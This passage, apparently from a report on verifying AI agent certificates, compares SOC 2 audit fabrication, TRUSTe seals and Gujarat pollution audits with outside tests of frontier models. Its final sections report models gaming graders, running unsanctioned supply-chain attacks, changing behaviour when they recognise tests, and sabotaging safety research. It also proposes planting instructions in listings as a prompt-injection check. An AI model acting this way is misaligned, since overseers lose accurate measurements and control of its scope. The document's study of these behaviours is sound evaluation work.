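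The best innocent explanation is that the files were drafts, with default text for the auditor to replace. According to DeepDelver, Delve told one customer that a draft was only a starting point. Comparing drafts with the final reports would test this explanation. DeepDelver compared them for the payments company Ziina and found that only the auditor's digital signature had changed. It showed a second example and asserted that the rest were the same. It would be more convincing if someone without a grievance compared a random sample of final reports with their drafts.

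DeepDelver judged that a report on Lovable by another auditor, Prescient, did contain tests and conclusions specific to Lovable, although its description and list of controls still followed Delve's template.

### Identical public pages

Delve also hosted trust pages, where companies publicly list their security measures. Anyone could have compared these pages without a leak. DeepDelver collected 322 that covered only SOC 2 and found the same 51 controls on 321 of them. The exception had extra items left over from European data protection rules.

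Companies that complete the same programme would publish the same list even if they were all honest. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Oliver finds the matching lists hard to reconcile with Delve's claim to customise its programmes. That is a fair criticism of Delve's marketing, but the matching lists do not show that any company lacked any control.

DeepDelver says its own company's page was complete at the first login, before anyone had done any work, and listed a penetration test (a simulated attack) that never happened. An outsider could check for this pattern by saving copies of new customers' pages, starting on their first day. If a page's list is full on day one and never changes, it does not record completed work.

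### Conclusions in unfinished drafts

Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results but still had blank spaces for the customer's signature, system description and network diagram. DeepDelver argues that no auditor can reach a conclusion about a system that nobody has yet described.

That would be right for a finished opinion, but for a draft we again have to rule out default text. The customer may also have uploaded screenshots and other evidence before it filled in the description, so a blank description does not prove that the auditor had seen no evidence. The auditor's working papers would show whether it had, because they should record who examined which evidence and when.

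Dates can help readers judge a report when the working papers are private. One allegation IANS lists is that conclusions existed before observation periods had ended. This would be difficult to excuse in a final Type II report, because an auditor cannot know in August whether a control will keep working until October.

### Who the auditors were

DeepDelver says that over 99% of Delve's customers in a six-month period used either Accorp or Gradient, which handled ISO 27001 audits. From the firms' addresses and company records, it concluded that both firms, which Delve had presented as American, operated from India and that their American offices were mostly virtual or mailing addresses. A director of Gradient reportedly offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000.

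Some of this has ordinary explanations. Accountants can work remotely, an American firm can employ staff in India, and good software can make an audit cheaper. An address search can expose a false claim about location, but a firm with a real office may also sign a report without checking the evidence.

The AICPA's notice lists more relevant checks: whether the signatory has a licence, whether the firm takes part in peer review (in which other accountants examine its work), and whether it followed professional standards. A reader can look up a licence with a state board. Compliance with the standards is harder to check from outside, although the number of reports a firm issues gives some indication. If five examiners each work 1,800 hours a year and together sign 500 reports, they have an average of 18 hours to examine and write each one.

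### What one reader could have noticed

Several of the alleged faults were visible in a single report or account. The clues below come from DeepDelver, and readers have to take its word for those that only the customer could notice.

| Clue | Who could notice it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor sampled new contractors at a company that had none | The customer | A line left over from another audit |
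| The auditor saw evidence of daily backups at a company that made none | The customer | A misread setting |
| The result for cyber insurance discusses incidents instead of insurance | Any reader | A drafting error |
| The report claims all five criteria but tests only security | Any reader | Old wording from a broader template |
| One audit firm's cover carries another firm's licence number | A reader who looks up the number | The wrong cover on a draft |
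| The platform offers finished minutes for a board meeting | The customer | A sample to rewrite |

The customer was in the best position to notice any fabrication but had little reason to complain. DeepDelver admits that its own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, let false answers go to prospective buyers, and kept quiet because it wanted the contracts.

Some buyers never opened the report. Others asked for the penetration test itself, and the company lost several deals because it had only run an automated scan and could not produce one. Those buyers found the gap by asking for one underlying document, without comparing hundreds of reports.

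Mondaq suggests that recipients ask further questions, such as which systems the report covers and what has changed since the tests. It also advises them to be curious when dozens of organisations all report zero incidents, but a buyer with only one report cannot see that pattern.

### Why it took a leak

Auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to specified readers because the reports contain sensitive details, so a buyer rarely has many from the same auditor. The exposed spreadsheet supplied hundreds at once, which made it obvious that the reports followed a template.

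Leaks are an unreliable safeguard because they depend on an accident or on someone willing to take a risk, and the person who publishes the files can select or alter them. Here, Kaushik's email confirms that the spreadsheet existed and linked to draft reports, and each customer can compare the leaked file with its own copy. If the files are genuine, the text matches hold whether or not DeepDelver is honest, but its statements about missing contractors and invented board meetings still depend on its honesty.

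Official inspectors can obtain files without waiting for a leak. Oliver recalls that inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of 30 audits at the audit firm BF Borgers. The US securities regulator later charged the firm with fabricating audit documentation. Those inspections cover auditors of public companies, while state boards and peer reviewers do much of the checking of SOC 2 work at private companies.

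The AICPA has told peer reviewers to look for copied work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says that reviewing a single file is often not enough. Where reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may select about five reports from different partners in the firm and compare them with each other and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests count against the firm. The AICPA planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process, starting on 1 June 2026.

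Comparing five reports is enough to catch an auditor who copies every report, but it is less effective against one who copies only some. If 30% of a firm's reports came from the same template, a random sample of five would include at least two of them, the minimum for a match, only about 47% of the time.

### Comparing credentials from one issuer

The booking service could apply the same method to agent credentials by storing the ones it receives and comparing those from each issuer every month. Because credentials are structured files, software can do most of the comparison.

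Two agents that took the same test should have the same test name, version and test data hash, but different results. If a shopping agent and a coding agent both score exactly 0.82 for planning and 0.75 for tool use, or link to the same test report, the issuer should explain why. The issuer may have certified one product under two names, so the service should first check whether the agents share a model and configuration.

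An issuer's failure rate is another sign of how rigorous it is. DeepDelver says Delve assured its company that no customer had ever failed an audit. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that professional rules may prohibit advertising a "100% pass rate" because it creates unjustified expectations. In the earlier example, the rigorous issuer passed 78% of applicants and the lax one about 97%. The chance of passing 20 applicants in a row would be less than 1% for the rigorous issuer and about 57% for the lax one. The service should ask for first-attempt results and count withdrawals as well as failures.

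Dates and signatories are easier to check. The tests should end before the issuer signs, and the tested version of the agent should have existed when they began. If an issuer signs 200 credentials in a day and says that human testers spent a week on each agent, it should have enough testers to do that work. If a credential names a separate assessor, the service can ask the assessor whether it did the work. The service can also check any licence the assessor claims, and whether the issuer pays the assessor or sends it most of its clients.

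These checks mainly catch careless fabrication. An issuer that expects them can use a language model to vary the wording and generate plausible scores, including a few failures. So finding no match between credentials is only weak reassurance, though a match is a reason for suspicion. For a large booking, the service could ask for the agent's test logs and repeat a few of the attacks itself.

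## Who chooses and pays the auditor: website privacy seals and factory pollution audits

Delve's critics had the audit reports but no independent record of the security controls the reports described. Researchers studying two older markets could check assessors' claims by testing how websites with a privacy seal treated visitors and by measuring a factory's smoke and waste water a second time. In both markets, the company being assessed normally paid the assessor, as vendors do under AIUC-1.

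### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, started in 1997 as a non-profit that certified websites' privacy practices. Sites that met its requirements could show a seal, typically on the page where visitors registered or paid. *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008) describes TRUSTe as the largest scheme of its kind, with over 2,000 members. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a warning for agent certificates.

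In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether TRUSTe's privacy seal identified safer sites. He had reason to doubt it, because TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, earned no fee from applicants it rejected, and relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a change, order an on-site audit or revoke a seal, and it had revoked two seals in ten years.

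Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with results from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. It also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. The comparison covered about half a million popular sites and included a competing seal, BBBOnLine. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

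| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with a TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. These checks address the possibility that members did worse because they ran complex sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

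The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is thin because it rests on three bad sites. If its members had failed at the same 2.5% rate as other sites, there would still have been about a 7% chance of three or fewer failures. Edelman's estimates of the seal's advantage are not statistically significant. He writes that the advantage also holds among complex sites, but his estimate for those sites is negative.

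BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely. Each had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The extra work contributed to a backlog, and its privacy seal program closed in July 2008 with just over 700 members.

TRUSTe replied on its blog that SiteAdvisor was a potentially useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy. It added that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in the programme, and that a third was on TRUSTe's list because of a database error. The point about privacy is fair, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what its software could do. A site could therefore honestly pass TRUSTe's review and fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman argues that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever its rules cover. TRUSTe also wrote that it "will err on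 the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which means accepting more false passes.

### How a certificate can be a bad sign

In the earlier example, all 100 agents applied to the lax issuer. Edelman's result is possible because in real markets some don't. Suppose again that 80 of the agents are safe and 20 are unsafe, but only 40 of the safe ones apply, because the others have customers who already know them. All 20 unsafe agents apply, because they need the certificate most. The issuer passes 99% of its safe applicants and 90% of its unsafe ones.

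| | Safe agents | Unsafe agents | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 39.6 | 18 | 69% |
| Not certified | 40.4 | 2 | 95% |

Safe agents are still slightly more likely to pass the issuer's test, yet the certificate is now a reason for suspicion. The booking service needed to be about 91% sure that an agent was safe, so it should refuse the certified agents and accept the rest, although a simple rule in its software would do the opposite.

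The odds formula needs one more factor to show this. Let *a* be the share of safe agents that apply and *b* the share of unsafe agents that apply. A certificate then multiplies the odds that an agent is safe by:

(*a*/*b*) × (*s*/*f*)

In the example, the multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1, or 0.55, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 2.2:1. Edelman's counts give a multiplier of about 0.45 for the TRUSTe seal and about 2.4 for BBBOnLine, though the BBBOnLine figure is very uncertain because it rests on only three bad sites.

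A better test can make up for a bad pool of applicants. If the same 60 agents had applied to the rigorous issuer from the earlier example, the multiplier would be 4.75 and 95% of the certified agents would be safe.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive because some visitors never learn that it is worthless and others judge it by its past members. Otherwise, buyers should eventually notice, and sites should then stop paying for it. TRUSTe's history fits the second explanation. By SiteAdvisor's tests, none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4% apparently because it covers TRUSTe's whole list and not only popular sites. Edelman had no test results from the early years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

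The same could happen with an issuer of agent certificates. Well-known companies would join first and give the certificate its reputation, and later applicants would benefit from it. The booking service would learn more from the last 50 certificates issued than from the well-known companies listed on the issuer's home page.

### The renewals TRUSTe missed

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified every member each year, but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC's Federal Register notice, *True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc., Doing Business as TRUSTe, Inc* (2014), instead describes the failure as affecting almost 1,000 companies from June 1997. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following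 March, forbids the company from misrepresenting its certification process.

The agency also objected to statements about TRUSTe's own status. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, and for five years afterwards it recertified some sites whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit. One commissioner dissented on this charge because TRUSTe had told its clients about the change and asked them to correct the wording. Even so, visitors to those sites still read a false account of the issuer's financial interest.

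TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal programme* (2014) quotes his explanation that over 90% of multi-year clients had two-year contracts, so most of them had a review every other year. Even if he is right, a visitor could not tell a site that TRUSTe had reviewed the month before from one it had last reviewed 23 months before.

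The FTC's allegation covered only the annual renewals, but Chan and colleagues claim that TRUSTe often did no checks at all. They cite *Privacy Self-Regulation in Crisis?* (Connolly, Greenleaf and Waters, 2014), which accuses the company of conflicts of interest, false claims of certification and exclusions in the fine print. The paper also blames regulators for responding slowly to warnings. Edelman had presented his findings at a workshop in 2006, eight years before the settlement.

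### Factory audits in Gujarat

TRUSTe's record shows what can go wrong when applicants pay the issuer, but not which changes would help. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a set of changes in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit with the state's pollution control board. The auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the air and wastewater. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, auditors must renew their approval every two years, may not audit a factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their approval for false reports.

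Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Factories under the usual arrangement paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The booking service could compare an agent certificate's price with the likely cost of the tests behind it.

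The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put 233 of them under new terms, and the other 240 kept the usual arrangement. The new terms had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
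3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The visits were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges were a good choice for the re-checks because they had experience with the same measurements but could never audit these factories, so they had no need to please them as clients.

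Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the factories audited under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks, as might be expected if auditors were inventing readings that would pass without attracting attention.

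The pattern was similar across all the pollutants.

| | Usual arrangement | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by re-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, by auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reported pass was right | 66% | 92% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others, assuming that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as excessive. The new terms cut false passes by about 80%. The multiplier *s*/*f* from the booking example rose from about 1.5 to about 7, so auditors resembled the lax issuer under the usual arrangement and came close to the rigorous one under the new terms.

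In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both the old and new terms. A comparison within firms shows that they reported more pollution under the new terms, so better auditors joining the scheme would not explain the change. An audit firm's name is therefore incomplete evidence of how reliable its reports are. The booking service would learn more from a credential that also included who selected the assessor, who paid, and whether anyone re-checks the results.

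### Cleaner factories

About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new terms also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few factories under the usual arrangement had extremely high readings, which widened the gap between the groups. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those factories had records of violations and their other samples were also dirty.

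The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The dirtiest factories had cleaned up, while those slightly over the limit had mostly stayed there. This matches how the pollution board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

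Accurate certificates would probably influence agent developers in the same way. Chan and colleagues hope for "races to the top", in which developers improve their agents because counterparties prefer those with good certificates. That requires counterparties such as booking services to turn some agents away. If they refuse only agents that fail half of all prompt injection tests, a developer whose agent fails 5% has no reason to fix it.

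### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every treated factory received all four changes at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and pay for accuracy. Testing every combination of the four would have split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group for reliable estimates.

The parts may also work only together. If auditors earn more but nobody checks them, they can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Re-checks are less effective if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment removes that motive for leniency, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will still skip them.

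When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new terms jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This is some evidence that the pay had an effect, but it was not randomly assigned, so something else could have changed at the same moment. Re-checks may also have had an effect. Under the usual arrangement, auditors became more accurate after a college had re-checked one of their clients, presumably because they realised that it could happen again.

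For AI agents, this is a reason not to copy only the cheapest part. AIUC already approves the auditors for its certificate, so it could assign them to vendors at random and pay them from a common fund. Vendors could then no longer pick a lenient auditor, but there would still be no re-check of AIUC's own technical tests.

The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate a cost of about $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300 from cleaner air and water.

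### How many certificates to re-check

If 5% of an issuer's certificates are false, the chance that 45 randomly chosen ones are all sound is 0.95^45, or about 10%. So 45 random re-checks have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false certificate, provided that every false certificate fails its re-check.

The number of re-checks needed depends much more on the rate of false certificates than on the size of the issuer. For a 90% chance of finding at least one false certificate, the re-checker needs about 2.3 divided by the fraction of certificates that a re-check would show to be false. If 1% are false and a re-check recognises all of them, that means 230 re-checks. If 5% are false but a re-check recognises only half of them, it means 91.

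Finding one false certificate doesn't prove that an issuer is lax. In the original booking example, about 2.6% of the rigorous issuer's certificates were false, so re-checking 45 of them would reveal at least one false certificate 69% of the time. The number of false certificates is more informative, because 45 re-checks would reveal about one on average at the rigorous issuer and eight at the lax one.

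The sample must also be random, and the issuer must not know in advance which certificates are in it. An issuer that chooses the sample will choose good certificates, and if it knows which agents will be re-checked, it can test those properly and neglect the rest.

### When penalties deter

Let *g* be what an issuer gains from a false certificate, *q* the chance of getting caught, and *L* what the issuer loses if caught. An issuer that cares only about money won't issue one if *q* × *L* is greater than *g*, that is, if *L* is greater than *g*/*q*.

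If a false pass earns an issuer $10,000 and re-checks catch 20% of false passes, the issuer must lose more than $50,000 when caught for false passes to be unprofitable. If re-checks catch only 1%, the loss must exceed $1 million, which a small issuer may be unable to pay. Re-checks and penalties can partly replace each other, but neither deters false passes without the other. Besides fines, an auditor in Gujarat could lose its approval and all future audit income, and an agent certifier might lose an insurance partner or the trust of large verifiers.

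TRUSTe's settlement comes to about $200 for each missed review. If a review had cost $500, for example, skipping it would have been profitable even if TRUSTe had been certain of getting caught, unless it expected to lose members. The order improved the incentive for later years, since a violation could cost up to $16,000. At that maximum, a chance of detection above about 3% would deter TRUSTe from skipping a $500 review.

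Heavy penalties can also make an honest issuer too cautious. If it could lose $1 million for each unsafe agent it passes and nothing for each safe agent it rejects, it will reject many safe agents. The re-check therefore has to be good enough to distinguish a careless assessment from bad luck, which is harder when checking an agent's behavior than a factory's emissions.

### Re-checking an agent

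In Gujarat, a re-checker could repeat the auditor's measurement at the same chimney, usually about ten days later. The smoke would have changed somewhat by then, so the researchers judged each auditor on the average difference across several pollutants. An agent's behavior varies more, even when the input is identical, so the re-checker has to compare failure rates.

Suppose an issuer certifies that an agent followed planted instructions in 3 of 500 attempts, or 0.6%. A re-checker makes 200 new attempts of the same kind and will dispute the certificate if the agent follows the planted instructions five or more times.

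| True failure rate | Expected failures in 200 attempts | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6%, as certified | 1.2 | Under 1% |
| 1.5% | 3 | About 18% |
| 5% | 10 | About 97% |

The re-check nearly always exposes an agent that fails 5% of the time, but it usually misses one that fails at two and a half times the certified rate. If all the issuer's false certificates were of this milder kind, 45 re-checks would have only about a 34% chance of exposing one, instead of 90%. More attempts per agent would help, and since software can run them, they may cost far less than another trip to a factory. The re-checker should also repeat the test before disputing a certificate, because even if all 45 certificates were accurate, the chance that at least one agent failed five times through bad luck could be as high as about 30%.

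The result of a re-check may also differ from the first result simply because the operator has since changed the agent. A re-checker should therefore test both the version the assessor examined, to see whether the original assessment was sound, and the version now in use, to see whether the certificate still applies. The issuer would need to preserve the earlier version with its settings and tools. If only the current version does badly, that is a reason to suspend the certificate but not to punish the assessor.

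Preserving the old version won't always be possible, because the operator may depend on a model that another company runs and later withdraws, and the web pages or services the agent used may change. In that case, the re-checker could repeat a sample of tests within days of the first assessment, as the engineering colleges did.

Surprise checks are also harder to arrange. An operator that recognises a re-checker's account or test pages can run a more careful agent for the check. Factories in Gujarat could do something similar during ordinary audits, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a factory could run its filters that day. The booking service can surprise agents more easily, since they already visit it in the normal course of business. It could plant a harmless instruction in a fictional hotel's listing, such as a request to add a certain word to the booking notes, and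 record which certified agents follow it.

The biggest difference from Gujarat is that factories there were legally required to file an audit, so they couldn't avoid a strict auditor by going without one or by joining an easier scheme. As long as agent certificates are voluntary, an issuer that adopts random assignment and surprise re-checks may lose customers to one that doesn't. Verifiers can counter this by accepting only certificates whose issuers allow such checks. They could also share the expense. If a re-check cost $2,000, testing 45 of an issuer's certificates would cost $90,000, or $900 each for a group of 100 booking services.

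## What rigorous assessment looks like: outside tests of frontier models

Two organisations publish unusually detailed accounts of how they test AI models. METR is a non-profit research group that measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable ("frontier") models, sometimes before their release. Neither certifies agents. They mostly test the models on which companies build agents, so the booking service can't learn from their results whether a particular purchasing agent is safe. But their reports show how much detail a verifier should expect from an assessor, including an admission when a result is unreliable.

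### What a time horizon measures

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The main test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, not how long the model can run, as eWeek explains in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

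METR gets the estimate by fitting a curve to the results. In a simple version, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 2.8 hours and about 91% of those that take 1.1 hours. A verifier that needs an agent to succeed nearly every time should therefore consider tasks much shorter than the headline time horizon.

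### Three scores for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In some runs, the model put hidden code that revealed information about METR's grading tests in its intermediate submissions. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

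An assessor can count such runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. To see how much this choice matters, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The example's horizons below come from the formula above, with *b* equal to 1.

| Cheating runs | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
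|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 | 6.9 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6 | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 | 37 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the model did the work as instructed. This score may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success instead measures how often the model could get a passing grade by any means.

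Leaving the runs out was not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The curve was then poorly constrained at its upper end, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement is reasonable, but readers should treat it as expert opinion that rests partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

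### What one number on a credential would hide

If an issuer turned METR's report into a credential like the sample agent credential, with a single field for the time horizon, it could enter 11.3 hours and truthfully add that the figure came from METR's standard method. According to Transformer, that figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The verifier would see two models of similar ability, without learning that METR had detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

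The booking service should care more about the cheating than about the horizon. If a purchasing agent can't find a room within the customer's budget, the service wants it to report back, but an agent that cheats might exploit a fault in the discount form instead.

An issuer that wanted to impress could report 270 hours, which would look like a breakthrough. All three figures come from the same runs, so rechecking the arithmetic would reveal no error in any of them. The verifier needs the scoring rule, the interval and METR's statement that the figures are not robust.

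A cheating rate needs the same care. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. An assessor therefore has to examine what the model did, and the detected rate may be lower than the true one. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives AISI's rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%. AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal as cheating, so a verifier can't compare this figure directly with METR's results. According to METR, the wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

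### A result with the safeguards off

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's next flagship model, carried out before its public release. AISI wanted to know whether the model would attack targets outside the agreed limits of a security exercise, as other models had done in recent incidents. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so the model's actions did not affect real systems. AISI also turned off the model's cyber classifiers, safeguards designed to block unauthorised hacking, to measure what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

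GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, two earlier models.

The 29.2% rate is for the model without its classifiers. If the classifiers stopped 95% of these attacks (an invented figure), the rate with them on would be about 1.5%. Both rates would be true of "GPT-6 Astra". A business that deals with the released product would care most about the second, but it could use the first to judge what to expect when a classifier misses an attack. A credential that gave either rate without stating whether the classifiers were on would mislead some readers.

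The model often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A plain refusal might have lowered the rate. AISI also tried stricter instructions, which stated that only the listed local systems were in scope, and the model still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

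OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation, based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. In AISI's test, however, it completed more than four times as many attacks as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI's tasks came from everyday programming and AISI designed its scenarios around known failures in security exercises. But an issuer could write a credential that said "stays within its authorised scope", cite OpenAI's result and leave out AISI's. The booking service's situation doesn't closely resemble either test. OpenAI claims in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, which is more relevant to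 the service. But that claim comes from the developer, and it is useful only to someone who knows how often the predecessor failed.

The environment is also part of the configuration. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on that network is above about 78%.

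AISI spent much of its report on reasons not to apply the result elsewhere, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was there to respond, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. Publishing that mistake next to its most striking result gives readers a reason to believe the rest of the report. AISI plans to test future models from two starting points, one inside the network and one outside.

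### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave more carefully during a test even if its operator does nothing to make it do so. AISI calls this evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result.

Models can be good at working out what environment they are in. AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in.

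In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the user. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. These figures describe one 2025 model in scenarios designed to elicit covert actions, so they don't give a rate for newer models or for ordinary use.

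Simple arithmetic shows how large the error could be. Let *r* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *a* its failure rate in those runs, and *u* its failure rate in the rest. The assessor measures:

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

Suppose a purchasing agent obeys 10% of planted instructions in normal use but only 1% when it recognises a test, which it does in 80% of test runs. The assessor will measure a failure rate of 2.8%, and extra runs will only make the assessor more certain of the wrong number. Likewise, if a test finds no failures, the upper bound it gives on the failure rate applies only to how the agent behaves in tests.

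An assessor that can read the model's reasoning could discard the runs in which the model says it suspects a test. If the model always said so, 200 of 1,000 runs would remain, with 20 failures, which gives the correct rate of 10%. But if the model says so only half the time, another 400 runs will look normal, and the assessor would find about 24 failures in 600 runs, or 4%.

AISI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a tool that imitates the setting in which a company would use a model as a coding agent. None of the models tested could reliably tell the tool's output from records of real use, but the study still lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

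In April 2026 AISI published results from tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Some of the tests measured how often a model actively continued a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. AISI urged caution because models were becoming more aware of evaluations and because its tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. The zero for Claude Opus 4.7 may mean that the model is safer, or that it has become better at recognising the test.

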